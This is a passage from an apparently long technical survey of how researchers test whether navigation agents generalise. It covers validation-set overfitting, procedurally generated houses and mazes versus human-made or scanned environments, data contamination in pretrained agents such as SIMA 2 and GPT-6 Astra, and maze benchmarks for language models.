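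Reporting the maximum score reached during training can also change a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues showed that CURL, another of the Atari algorithms, had looked better than DER partly because its published results used this maximum. The highest published score in Obstacle Tower's test towers, 23.6 floors, has a similar weakness, as do the best-of-training results in *KAGE-Bench*.

The usual remedy is to choose the version on a separate validation set, as Savinov and colleagues did. The chosen version's validation score is still too high, but its test score is not, provided that nobody changes the agent after seeing that score.

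Researchers who choose an agent by its validation score can still choose the wrong one. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) uses ALFRED, a benchmark in which an agent follows instructions such as "Put a chilled pan on the counter" in simulated rooms. ALFRED has one set of unseen rooms for validation and another for testing. Researchers don't have the correct action sequences for the test rooms and can submit an agent's actions for scoring only once a week.

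Kim and colleagues improved their model step by step, checking each change in the unseen validation rooms. Giving it a wider view raised its success rate from 4.7% to 9.3%, and two further changes raised it to 11.8% and then 13.8%. They submitted the best version for testing and compared it with two earlier models:

| Model | Unseen validation rooms | Unseen test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| LWIT | 9.7% | 8.4% |
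| ABP | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' model | 13.8% | 8.6% |

Their model went from first place to a distant second, barely ahead of LWIT. ABP did better in the test rooms than in the validation rooms, so the test rooms weren't simply harder. Kim and colleagues think they had fitted their design choices to the look of one set of unseen rooms. The simulator has only 120 rooms, so a model could gain a lot by suiting a few of them.

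Luck in training probably contributed too. The same model's success rate varied by about 3 points between training runs, which is more than either of the last two improvements. Kim and colleagues suggest ranking methods by their average over several training runs instead of by a single run.

They also suspect that results like theirs are common but rarely published. After a poor test score, researchers are likely to keep changing the model until it does well, and by then they have begun to fit it to the test rooms. ALFRED's weekly submission limit slows this but can't prevent it, since it still allows about 50 a year.

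AlphaNav is a more recent example of how to limit the problem. Karim and colleagues chose among saved versions using 100 episodes in the buildings where the agent had trained, and used 300 to choose settings such as how confident the agent must be before it stops. Only then did they test the agent in the 11 new buildings. Afterwards they calculated how much higher the score would have been if they had chosen the stopping threshold using the test results:

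| How the threshold is chosen | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|
| In advance, in training buildings | 53.3% |
| Best threshold for each new building | 54.2% |
| Best threshold for each episode | 61.5% |

Nobody could use the last two methods in practice, because they require knowing the outcomes beforehand. The more choices researchers make using the test results, the higher the score, even though the agent hasn't changed.

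Researchers can collectively overuse a test set even if each group tests its final agent only once. Karim and colleagues compare their agent with about 20 other published results from the same 11 buildings. If researchers keep the ideas that score well there and drop the others, their agents may gradually become tuned to those buildings.

This is easy to avoid with generated mazes, because anyone with the generator can generate a new test set for each final comparison. Ranking the final agents of the Obstacle Tower contest in 50 new towers would have taken more computing time, but it would have removed the advantage of repeated submissions and made the averages far more precise.

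## From 2022: Generated houses and whether the generator matters

Testing on fifty new towers would rank Obstacle Tower's agents more precisely, but those towers would all follow the same generator's rules. An agent could come first in every one and still fail in a tower designed by a person. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, found failures of this kind in 2D games.

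They took four games that already had five human-made levels each and wrote a generator for every game. In Frogs the player crosses roads and rivers, in Solarfox and Boulderdash it collects gems, and in Zelda it has to fetch a key and leave through a door. The agents met a new generated level in every training episode. Justesen and colleagues then tested them on 30 hard generated levels and on the five human-made ones. The table follows the agent that did best on each game's hard generated levels and gives its scores as a share of the maximum:

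| Game | Hard generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

The Solarfox agent did about as well on human-made levels as on generated ones, though this result comes from a single training run. The Frogs agent won more than half of the hard generated levels but none of the human-made ones.

Justesen and colleagues compared the two kinds of level by mapping 1,000 generated levels and the five human-made ones for each game, with similar levels placed close together. The human-made Solarfox levels fell among the generated ones. In Boulderdash, all five lay far outside, probably because the generator made irregular caves while people had left a fixed amount of open space. One human-made Frogs level starts with a river on the player's own row, which the generator never produces. The other four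 lay close to a group of generated levels, but the agent lost those too. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain this, so the agent can apparently fail on a level even when it lies close to generated ones on such a map.

In Zelda, agents did better on the kind of level they had trained on. Agents trained on only four human-made levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while the best agent trained on generated levels scored 0.96 there. On the hard generated levels, the agents trained on human-made levels scored 2.37, and the best agent trained on generated levels scored 4.51. The comparison on human-made levels is weak evidence because it uses only one test level.

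### How ProcTHOR builds a house

A household robot has to work in homes that people designed, and researchers have few of those to train in. An artist needs a long time to model a house, and scanning a real one takes special cameras and a lot of cleaning up. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, therefore wrote a generator for furnished houses. It works roughly as follows:

1. It starts from one of 16 room lists, such as a bedroom connected to a bathroom, plus a kitchen and a living room.
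2. It cuts pieces off a simple outline to get the shape of the house, then divides the inside into the listed rooms.
3. It connects the rooms with doors according to rules. A bathroom usually has one entrance, for example, and often opens off a bedroom.
4. It chooses materials and light. Walls get one of 40 plain colours or 122 textures, and the lighting can imitate morning, dusk or night.
5. It places large furniture from a library of 1,633 objects. Each category carries notes on where it belongs, so a sofa can go in a living room but not in a bathroom, and a fridge stands against a wall. Some objects come in groups, such as a dining table with four chairs. The generator leaves enough floor free for the agent to move around.
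6. It hangs windows and paintings on the walls and puts small objects on the furniture, such as cups on a kitchen counter.

A workstation with four graphics cards produced 10,000 training houses, each with one to ten rooms, in an hour. Another 1,000 houses are for validation and 1,000 for testing. The researchers also divided the library's objects between the three sets, so both the furniture and the floor plans in the held-out houses are unfamiliar.

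However, the six steps above produced all 12,000 houses. To test agents in houses made another way, the team had professional 3D artists build ten more, called ArchitecTHOR, with five for validation, five for testing and none for training. The validation houses have four to eight rooms and an average of 121 objects, compared with 76 in the generated houses.

### From 10 training houses to 10,000

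The agents had to find an object of a given category using only a camera and memory. Deitke and colleagues trained them on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated houses and stopped training each agent when it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes. This made their training scores the same, so only their test scores could differ.

Besides ArchitecTHOR, the test places were the simulated apartments of RoboTHOR, the single rooms of AI2-iTHOR, which artists had also designed, and real homes from HM3D, a collection of 1,000 scanned buildings. These are the success rates:

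| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | Real scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 42.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 53.0% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 9.7% |

In RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, every tenfold increase in houses added 11 to 13 points, with no sign of levelling off. Some of this may come from longer training, since an agent with more houses probably needed more practice to reach 80%. Deitke and colleagues conclude that performance improves with more houses, but the other two columns are less regular. In the scans, training on 10,000 houses was no better than training on 100. In ArchitecTHOR, success fell by 1.4 points between 100 and 1,000 houses, though a difference that small across five houses could easily be chance.

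The main version of the agent, which also trained with randomised object materials, reached 55.0% in RoboTHOR and 75.7% in AI2-iTHOR without training in either. Earlier agents that trained in those collections reached 47.0% and 68.4%. This is strong evidence that generated houses can be better training material than a small number of handmade rooms, even when the test is in handmade rooms.

In the scans, the same agent succeeded only 9.0% of the time. After further training on scanned homes it reached 53.0%, so it was capable of the task. RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR run in the same simulator as ProcTHOR, which took many of its objects from that simulator, whereas a scan has the textures, lighting and flaws of photographs. The scanned homes also tend to be large. Because appearance and floor plan changed together, it is unclear from the scores which of them caused the failure.

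A success rate in "human-made places" also means little unless the places are named, because scores vary widely between them. One agent, with no extra training, succeeded in 75.7% of episodes in single rooms designed by artists, 31.4% in whole houses designed by artists and 9.0% in scans.

### Avalon's new worlds from the same rules

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark published at the same conference, has no human-made test environments. The agent has to survive on a generated island by finding food and avoiding predators and falls. Each of the 20 tasks has its own generator, which shapes the island so that the agent needs a particular skill. The "climb" generator, for instance, puts food only where the agent must climb to reach it. In every task, the reward is the change in the agent's energy.

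The basic test uses new worlds from the same generators as in training. By default the terrain varies a great deal, but the colours and shapes of trees, food and animals do not, so the test is a fairly narrow same-distribution one. Researchers can widen it because the software lets them set each factor separately, such as the width of a gap or the number of predators. Four of the tasks combine several skills in one world, for example by placing a ring of cliffs inside a ring-shaped chasm. These can test an agent on climbing and jumping together when it has practised them only separately.

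Avalon compares agents with people instead of testing them in human-made places. People wearing virtual-reality headsets played 1,000 generated worlds for a total of 215 hours. If an agent fails in a world where people do well, the world is probably not the cause. Albrecht and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms performed far below humans on Avalon's tasks. That comparison is fair within Avalon, but a high score there would not be direct evidence of how an agent would do in places Avalon's generators can't produce. ProcTHOR needed such evidence because its goal was agents that could work in homes.

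### Generating variations of the test building

The same group later tested agents in real buildings. For *Phone2Proc*, Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues (2023) began by scanning the building where the robot would be tested with a phone, which takes about ten minutes. The scan records the walls, door and window openings, and the position and size of large objects in 16 categories, such as beds, tables and refrigerators. It leaves out small objects, colours and lighting.

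The ProcTHOR generator then produced 1,000 variations of the building. The walls and the positions of the large furniture stayed the same, but a table in the scan could become any table of roughly the same dimensions in the library. The generator also varied the materials, lights and small objects each time, and scattered clutter such as boxes and dumbbells on the floor so the agent couldn't rely on one path.

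Both agents in the comparison had first trained on the 10,000 generated houses. One then trained for another 5 million steps on those houses, and the other on variations of the test building, with a separate copy for each building. In each of five places, a small wheeled robot looked for five objects from three starting points:

| Place | General houses only | Variations of this place |
|---|---|---|
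| RoboTHOR's real apartment | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Six-room apartment | 4 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Three-room apartment | 3 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Conference room | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Cafeteria | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| **All** | **34.7%** | **70.7%** |

The paper reports 234 real-world trials, 150 of them for this comparison. The overall difference of 36 points is far too large to attribute to chance, but the results for individual places are imprecise. In the cafeteria, the two agents' results differed by only two trials.

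The second agent had trained within the same walls, so its 70.7% is not a success rate in unfamiliar buildings. It seemed to find large targets, such as a television, by working out where it was from familiar furniture and then heading for the right room. It had to search for apples and vases, which had no fixed place in training. The 34.7% is the better estimate of how well an agent trained on generated houses performs in a building it has never seen.

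That figure is much higher than the 9.0% that a closely related agent scored in scanned homes, even though a real building surely resembles a generated house no more than a scan does. The scanned homes may have been larger or the targets harder to find, and flaws in the scans may have caused some of the agent's failures. A low score in scans is therefore uncertain evidence of how an agent would perform in real rooms.

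Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues also trained an agent in an exact replica of the RoboTHOR apartment, which had taken five days to model by hand. In the real apartment it succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, the same as the agent trained on variations, but it failed when the researchers moved a target by 1.5 metres. When they moved the dining furniture closer to the wall, it reported finding the television when it saw a lamp, presumably because the lamp had stood beside the television in the replica. With a different camera angle, it succeeded in 26.7% of 15 trials, compared with 66.7% for the agent trained on variations. Most of the other changes were tested only once each, but the results are consistent with an agent that has memorised a single layout.

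### Do simulated scores track real ones?

Each real-world trial in Phone2Proc took between 5 and 20 minutes, so researchers would like to know when they can rely on simulation. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this in a classroom, a lounge and two conference rooms at a university. They recorded each room with a phone for 20 to 30 minutes and turned the recording into a 3D model. Unlike in Phone2Proc, they made no variations of the model. The agent had to reach the spot where a given picture had been taken.

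Success in the models and in the real rooms had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means the results lie exactly on a rising straight line. A high correlation makes simulation useful for choosing between agents, but the simulated success rates can still be wrong. If three agents succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in simulation and 60%, 40% and 20% of the time in reality, the correlation is 1, but every simulated rate is 30 percentage points too high.

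Agents trained further in the models also did better in the real rooms. Their success rates were 20 points higher than that of an agent trained only on scanned homes, and 40 points higher than that of one trained only on homes modelled by designers. Chhablani and colleagues note that university rooms are unlike the homes in both collections. As in Phone2Proc, the gain comes from practising in the test location.

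The correlation applies to models of the same rooms where the robot later drove, so it doesn't establish that success in randomly generated houses predicts success in real ones equally well.

### Four generators and five policies

The artists' houses and scans in ProcTHOR's tests differ from generated houses in size, furniture and appearance, which makes the effect of the generator hard to separate. *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) isolates that effect much better. In its 2D navigation experiment, a simulated robot drives across a flat map and measures distances to obstacles with a laser, so wall textures and lighting don't affect the results. The robot also receives the direction and distance of the goal and has about 51 seconds to get there without hitting anything.

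The maps come from four generators:

- **Sparse** scatters obstacles of different shapes over open ground.
- **Maze** carves right-angled corridors and then removes some of the walls.
- **Graph** links random points by passages that meet at irregular angles.
- **Tiles** fits together small pieces that match at the edges, a method known as wave function collapse. It has four styles: scattered obstacles, labyrinth, warehouse and cavern.

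The researchers trained four specialist policies, each on one generator, and a combined policy on all four. Every policy had three training runs of 100 million steps, with new maps after each million. They then tested all of them on the same 1,000 new maps from each generator. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over the three runs:

| Trained on | Sparse maps | Mazes | Graph maps | Tile maps | Average |
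|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

A researcher with only the sparse generator would have trained the first policy, tested it on 1,000 new maps and reported 99.5% success. That figure would be precise and not inflated by memorisation, but the policy escapes from only about one maze in 30. It is practically tied with the combined policy on sparse maps but 73 points behind it on mazes.

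Transfer was also uneven. The maze specialist reached the goal on 84.6% of sparse maps, while the sparse specialist reached it in 3.3% of mazes. The sparse specialist drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of mazes. When the maze specialist failed in open spaces, it tended to overshoot the goal and circle it until time ran out, because it had learned to drive at a speed that suited corridors.

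Training on harder maps did not necessarily produce a more general policy. Mazes were the hardest maps for the other four policies, but the maze specialist had the second-lowest average. The tile specialist had the highest average of the four specialists, probably because its generator mixes open areas, corridors and scattered obstacles. It averaged 83.7% on the three kinds of map it had not trained on.

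The combined policy trained about a quarter as much on each kind of map as the specialist for that map, yet it beat every specialist or came within half a point of it. Jestel and colleagues call variety of generators the most important factor for generalisation. The specialists' results support this, but the combined policy's 91.5% comes entirely from generators it had trained on. To measure how it performs on unfamiliar generators, they would have had to train it on three generators and test it on the fourth, in all four combinations.

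Even with varied training, the combined policy ran out of time in 19.1% of mazes, usually because it didn't take a long detour away from the goal. The information an agent has can matter as much as the generator it trained on. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues gave a similar policy the next few steps of a route that a planning program had calculated from the map. Its success rate in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%, while adding a memory instead raised it to 81.0%. A simple hand-written controller that followed the planned route at 1 metre per second reached the goal on 96.8% of all maps, a higher rate than the combined policy achieved without a route.

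The researchers also tested the policies on a real robot in a small maze-like course. The sparse specialist hit the dividing wall, the combined policy entered the same dead end twice and failed, and the version with a memory got through. These demonstrations didn't measure a success rate, but they match the simulated results.

### Generators that use language and image models

ProcTHOR's variety comes from rules its designers wrote by hand. Two systems from 2026 leave more of the design to pretrained models. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a language model writes and runs code that builds outdoor scenes, such as a city district or a medieval village, in a commercial game engine. Other software checks the result for colliding or floating objects, and the language model corrects its code.

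The navigation agents were also pretrained models. They learned by collecting notes on what had worked, without any change to their networks. On 329 held-out episodes, notes from generated training scenes raised the largest agent's success rate from 20.2% to 26.8% at reaching coordinates and from 22.6% to 31.6% at finding an object. Practising in 30 different scenes instead of one, with the total fixed at 200 episodes, added 5.5 points for the same agent.

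A medium-sized agent succeeded in 90% of episodes on an outside benchmark, SimWorld-MMNav, after training in scenes that became harder as it improved, compared with 72% after training at a fixed difficulty and 50% without training. Justesen and colleagues had found a similar benefit in Frogs, where agents learned to win only if the levels started easy.

The benchmark may not be very independent of *SimWorld Studio*, however. *SimWorld Studio* is built on a software library called SimWorld, and the benchmark's name suggests that it belongs to the same family. The benchmark was also much easier than the held-out scenes. Without training, the agent succeeded in 50% of the benchmark's episodes but less than 1% of the held-out ones. The 90% success rate is good evidence that the adaptive training helped, but not that the agent copes better with other people's scenes than with held-out scenes from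 its own generator.

Liu, Qin and Wan (2026), in *SceneBloom*, generate furnished rooms and test the agents in real scanned homes. An image model draws a plausible arrangement of furniture for each part of a room, and a program rebuilds it in 3D without overlaps. The researchers trained a policy that decides where to search next for an object, using 40, 80 or 120 houses from one of four sources. They then tested it in 1,000 episodes across 36 scanned homes. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over three training runs:

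| Training houses | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 33.7 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| SceneBloom houses | 34.7 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| The same houses, furniture placed at random | 32.5 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Furniture placed by a language model | 34.0 | 34.1 | 34.4 |

Generated houses did at least as well as real ones here, in contrast with ProcTHOR's 9.0%. Much of this contrast comes from a difference between the agents. This agent used a separate program, trained on photographs, to recognise objects, so unlike ProcTHOR's it did not have to recognise real furniture after seeing only generated furniture. The learned policy only chose where to go, and the agent succeeded in 29.7% of episodes even with that policy untrained. The source of the houses could therefore affect only a small part of the result.

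Liu and colleagues attribute the lead over the other sources to realistic furniture arrangement. However, randomly placed furniture often blocks the way, which complicates their comparison with random placement. The largest connected area covered 98.4% of the walkable floor in SceneBloom's houses and 86.7% in the randomised ones, so the agent may have had less room to practise in the randomised houses. A lead of two or three points in 36 buildings is also uncertain. In an earlier comparison across 36 scanned buildings, Xu and colleagues could not distinguish a two-point gain from zero.

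When the researchers instead gave further training to an agent that could already navigate, the choice of houses made almost no difference. Its success in scanned homes went from 48.3% to 48.6% with SceneBloom rooms and to 47.6% with more real scans. One reason may be that the generated rooms were too easy to search. The agent couldn't see the target after turning a full circle at the start in 58.9% of the real test episodes, but in only 0.8% of the generated training episodes. Adding tall wardrobes raised the share for generated episodes to 16.4% and success in scanned homes to 49.5%.

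### Generated or human-made test places

Generated houses allow much more precise measurement of success rates. ArchitecTHOR has five test houses. If episodes in the same house are as weakly correlated as Karim and colleagues' results imply for scanned buildings, even unlimited episodes in five houses would give only as much precision as about 167 independent episodes. A success rate of 27% would then have a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. One attempt in each of ProcTHOR's 1,000 test houses would reduce this to ±3 points, and generating another thousand houses would take minutes.

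A generator also records exactly where it put everything. Liu and colleagues inspected the 864 scanned-home episodes from their last experiment and found 86 in which no target had the right label, such as a mirror labelled as a picture. An agent can't succeed in those episodes by finding what it was asked for, so a perfect searcher would score about 90%. Generated houses are also easy to change, which is why Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) chose ProcTHOR over more realistic-looking scans in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*. In their example, an agent finds the fridge in one apartment but fails from the same starting point after the furniture is moved.

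But a precise success rate is of little use if the test has the same gaps as the training generator, as the sparse specialist's 99.5% shows. People who design houses don't know the generator's rules, so their houses can expose habits that the generator's author never thought to check.

However, human-made environments also have their own patterns. AI2-iTHOR contains only single rooms, and scanned collections contain mostly large homes. People also made the Solarfox levels, but these were so similar to the generated levels that they were hardly a stricter test. How strict a test is depends on how its environments differ from the training environments, regardless of who made them.

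Measuring that difference would help, but Bono had objected that nobody could. Liu and colleagues partly answer him with a score that compares rooms by the furniture they contain and how it is arranged around the main piece, such as the bed. Real rooms from buildings held out of the reference set score close to 0 against that set. SceneBloom's rooms score 0.18, and those of three other generators score between 0.20 and 0.25. The score ignores colours, textures and the shapes of objects, and similar layouts don't guarantee similar results, as the lost Frogs levels showed. A designer could still use it to spot a generator whose rooms are unlike any real ones.

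A second generator with different rules is a good compromise for most mazes and games. It provides as many layouts as the first and, as Jestel and colleagues' table shows, can expose a failure that the first would never reveal. It can't support a claim about homes, which requires tests in more than five real homes. If a robot will only work in one building, the most useful test is in that building after someone has moved the furniture.

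## From 2022: Pretrained agents and what counts as unseen

Jestel and colleagues knew which generators were new to each of their policies because they had chosen all the training maps. Many recent agents, however, start from a pretrained model, a network trained on huge collections of text, pictures, video or recorded play. A benchmark designer doesn't control those collections and usually can't search them. The collections may contain the test mazes, written solutions, or hours of video of the same game, a problem known as contamination.

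Pretraining also makes the generalisation gap impossible to calculate, because nobody can list the training layouts of a model that has learned from much of the web. Researchers have only the test score, and they can't interpret it without considering what in the test was new to the model.

### One level out of 255

DeepMind still chose everything Gato learned from. It trained this single network in 2022 on text, captioned pictures and recordings of other agents performing 604 tasks. The DeepMind Lab recordings came from an IMPALA agent on 255 levels. DeepMind trained Gato on 254 of them and kept one for testing. In that level, the agent has to collect green apples before gold ones.

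On the levels it had trained on, Gato scored 91.4 on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and the agent it copied gets 100. There is no comparable score for the level held out of training. Ideally, the researchers would have shown the network a demonstration at the start of an episode, but it couldn't take in a long enough one. They instead trained it further on between one and 1,000 recorded episodes of the held-out level before testing it. Because the level was no longer unseen, the experiment measured how quickly a pretrained agent learns a new task, not whether it can succeed without that extra training.

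*A Generalist Agent* also compares kinds of pretraining, using a smaller network. A version pretrained only on the other DeepMind Lab levels came close to the maximum reward of 19, and adding recordings from other environments brought no visible gain. Pretraining on text and pictures alone also helped. The paper attributes this to DeepMind Lab's natural-looking images, which let skills learned from captioning pictures carry over. If so, an agent can be partly familiar with a 3D game before it has learned from any game.

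The held-out level was only partly new, since it has the same controls and the same kind of images as the other 254.

### What SIMA 2's tests measured

SIMA 2 is an agent built on Google's Gemini model. It sees the screen of a 3D game and controls it with a keyboard and mouse, like a human player. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, then tested it in places that were new in different ways. Some of the results are measurements and others are only descriptions:

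| Where | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten training environments | The saved state from which each task starts | Measured: about twice the success rate of the older SIMA 1, and close to that of people |
| ASKA, a survival game | The game | Measured: more than 10 points above SIMA 1 |
| Minecraft | The game, though Gemini knew about it | Measured: more than 10 points above SIMA 1, with successes in 26 of 50 kinds of task |
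| The Gunk, an adventure game | The game | Described: 15 to 20 minutes of progress while a person gave instructions |
| Worlds made by Genie 3 | The world and its photographic look | Described: the agent reached places it was told to find |
| Natural Genie 3 scenes, after practice in urban ones | The type of scene | Measured by a Gemini model: higher scores on most tasks |

The near-human results come from environments with the same maps, menus and items as in training. They are good evidence of skill in familiar games, but the results from ASKA and Minecraft are a better measure of generalisation.

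To judge how hard ASKA and Minecraft were, the team recruited people who had played other video games but neither of these. It counted only their first attempts, since people learn a game's basics within two or three tasks. On a subset of the tasks, these players succeeded in about 32% of attempts in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching this level but warns against a direct comparison, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

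Minecraft was new to SIMA 2 only in the sense that the agent's gameplay training data did not include it. The web is full of material about the game, and the team used it partly to test how well the agent could draw on Gemini's existing knowledge of it. ASKA is a stricter test because it came out only in June 2024, which reduces the risk of contamination. Some risk remains, since players post videos and guides as soon as a game appears. ASKA also resembles one of the training games, Valheim, another Viking survival game.

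However, knowing about games is not enough to play them. Without the extra training on gameplay, two Gemini models succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments. Written knowledge, such as which tool breaks stone, probably becomes much more useful once an agent has learned to walk, aim and use menus.

Unlike the generators that build mazes and houses, Genie 3 is a neural network that takes a written description or a picture and produces the images an agent sees as it moves around. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which announced the agent of that name, describes it as able to orient itself sensibly in these worlds but gives no success rate.

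The later Genie 3 experiment is a shifted test with scores. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then attempted tasks in natural ones, such as walking to a red mushroom. It improved on most of the natural tasks. A Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, and the agent had learned from the same kind of scores during practice. Some of the improvement could therefore come from behaviour that the scorer happens to favour. The team reduced this risk by adjusting the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings, but human ratings of the attempts in natural scenes would be stronger evidence.

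### Doom as an unseen game

In *Game-TARS*, ByteDance Seed (2025) trained an agent on recordings from more than 500 games. The recordings included a large amount of Minecraft, so the researchers used that game to test new tasks in a familiar setting. A small version of the agent succeeded in 72% of tasks that involved exploring and handling objects. SIMA 2, by contrast, was tested in Minecraft without training on any recordings of the game. Success rates in the same game can therefore measure different kinds of generalisation.

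The researchers tested the agent on unseen 3D games using ViZDoom and MiniWorld, the collection of simple environments that includes Farama's small first-person maze. In ViZDoom, they ran it on four standard maps and reported the average reward per episode. It beat GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost every map. Average reward, unlike a success rate, doesn't show how often the agent achieved a particular goal. The three other models are also weak baselines if, like the Gemini models in SIMA 2's tests, they had little training in controlling games. An agent trained in ViZDoom would have been a stronger baseline.

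Doom was probably not entirely new either. People have written about it for decades, and a collection of 500 popular games is likely to include other shooters. The result is reasonable evidence that practice in many games carries over to another one. It provides little evidence about new layouts, because the researchers used standard maps instead of generating new ones.

### GPT-6 Astra in scanned buildings

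By September 2026, a general-purpose model could navigate 3D buildings well without special training. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested OpenAI's model with one forward-facing camera image at a time, along with instructions, a step count and feedback on its actions. The model had no map, position sensor or depth measurements, and it had to stop at the goal within 500 steps.

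The researchers drew 50 episodes from each of four public datasets. In R2R and RxR, the agent follows written directions and must stop within 3 metres of the goal. In MP3D and HM3D, it searches for a type of object and must stop within 1 metre of a place from which the object is visible. The table compares Astra with LightNav-0, a navigation model that attempted the same episodes:

| Dataset | Task | Astra's success | Astra's SPL | LightNav-0's success | LightNav-0's SPL |
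|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | Follow directions | 78% | 0.65 | 58% | 0.54 |
| RxR | Follow directions | 92% | 0.77 | 72% | 0.64 |
| MP3D | Find an object | 56% | 0.22 | 20% | 0.08 |
| HM3D | Find an object | 82% | 0.44 | 66% | 0.38 |

Astra also beat the other released models that the team tested on these episodes. With only 50 episodes per dataset, though, each success rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. The comparison may also favour Astra somewhat, because LightNav-0 had to use Astra's camera settings instead of its own.

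Astra's main weakness was inefficient searching. In MP3D, it ran out of its 500 steps in ten of its 22 failures. Its successful routes were also slightly less efficient than LightNav-0's on every dataset, measured by SPL divided by success rate. That may be because Astra succeeded in some harder episodes that LightNav-0 failed.

All four sets of episodes come from the datasets' validation splits. The R2R and RxR splits are called "unseen", which means that their buildings are absent from the dataset's own training split. OpenAI, Astra's developer, did not have to follow that split, and the scans, directions and routes have been public for years, so some of them could have been in Astra's training data.

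Even so, memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of Astra's success. To use a published route, it would have to recognise the building from a camera image, work out its position without coordinates, and convert the route into turns and steps. The long detours in the object searches also don't look like recall. General familiarity with homes more likely helped, since a model trained on millions of photographs and descriptions can recognise a kitchen and predict where people keep a television. Testing in newly generated houses would rule out memorised buildings but not this general knowledge.

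### Mazes for language models

The 2026 maze tests for language models and vision-language models (which accept both pictures and text) are all 2D. In most of them the model receives the whole maze at once, so it has to plan a route but doesn't have to explore.

Success usually falls as these mazes grow. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 86% on 5×5 mazes to 42% on 9×9 mazes in the easier of two conditions, and from 34% to 14% in the harder one. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models fail on large maze images because they turn the picture into a grid of text, try paths one step at a time, and stop when a path is too long for the amount of text they may write. A high score on small mazes can therefore come from a method that fails on larger ones.

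*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) tests models in a text game where the maze is hidden. The model must find a key, a treasure chest and the exit. At each step it chooses a direction and reads what happened. Gemini 3.1 Flash Light succeeded in 79% and 71% of attempts on two groups of 3×3 mazes, and in 39% on 4×4 mazes with the same rules. GPT-5 Mini fell from 65% and 49% to 8%, about the same as an agent that moved at random.

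The 5×4 mazes add rivers that carry the player along and pits that teleport it. None of the lighter models beat the random agent's 3.2% success rate on them. In a few runs with stronger models, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%. These rates rose to 60% and 70% when the models wrote themselves a note before every move. The record of earlier moves already contained the information in the notes, so the models evidently had trouble keeping track of it without writing it down.

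A test from November 2026 separates larger mazes from unfamiliar rules. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) introduces MultiNet v2.0, in which a model sees a maze from above and moves through it one action at a time. The researchers told the models what the six actions were and where to go, but not how any object worked. Some mazes have keys and doors. Others have a switch that opens a distant gate if the agent operates it while standing on it. Three older models and two newer ones attempted the same 50 mazes:

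| Model | Solved, 15 mazes without switches | Solved, 35 mazes with switches | Solved, 20 largest mazes (14×14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 3 |

The newer models could handle longer routes but still didn't learn what the switches did. Astra tried to pick up switches as if they were keys and to open the gates directly as if they were doors. The older models reached a working switch in 38 of their 105 episodes with switches but operated one only twice, so reaching the switch was often not the obstacle.

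Familiarity with MiniGrid may even have lowered Opus 5.5's score. MultiNet is based on MiniGrid, a popular set of 2D environments. In MiniGrid, an agent picks up a key from the neighbouring square, but in MultiNet it has to stand on the key. Opus 5.5 tried to pick up keys from the neighbouring square 570 times and from the key's own square only seven times. All eight of its failures in mazes without switches ended in repeated actions of this kind.

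These results depend heavily on the set-up. By design, the models received pictures without a written description of the current state. In trials with the three older models on other mazes, adding that description raised the number of solved episodes from 5 to 27 out of 45. The test also has only one unfamiliar mechanism, switches, and no people attempted the mazes. It is good evidence that these models struggled with this new rule when they had to discover it from pictures, but other new rules might be easier.

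### What a newly generated maze rules out

The word "unseen" covers at least four kinds of novelty in these experiments:

| What is new | Example | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A maze generated after the model finished training | The rules, the controls and the generator's usual patterns |
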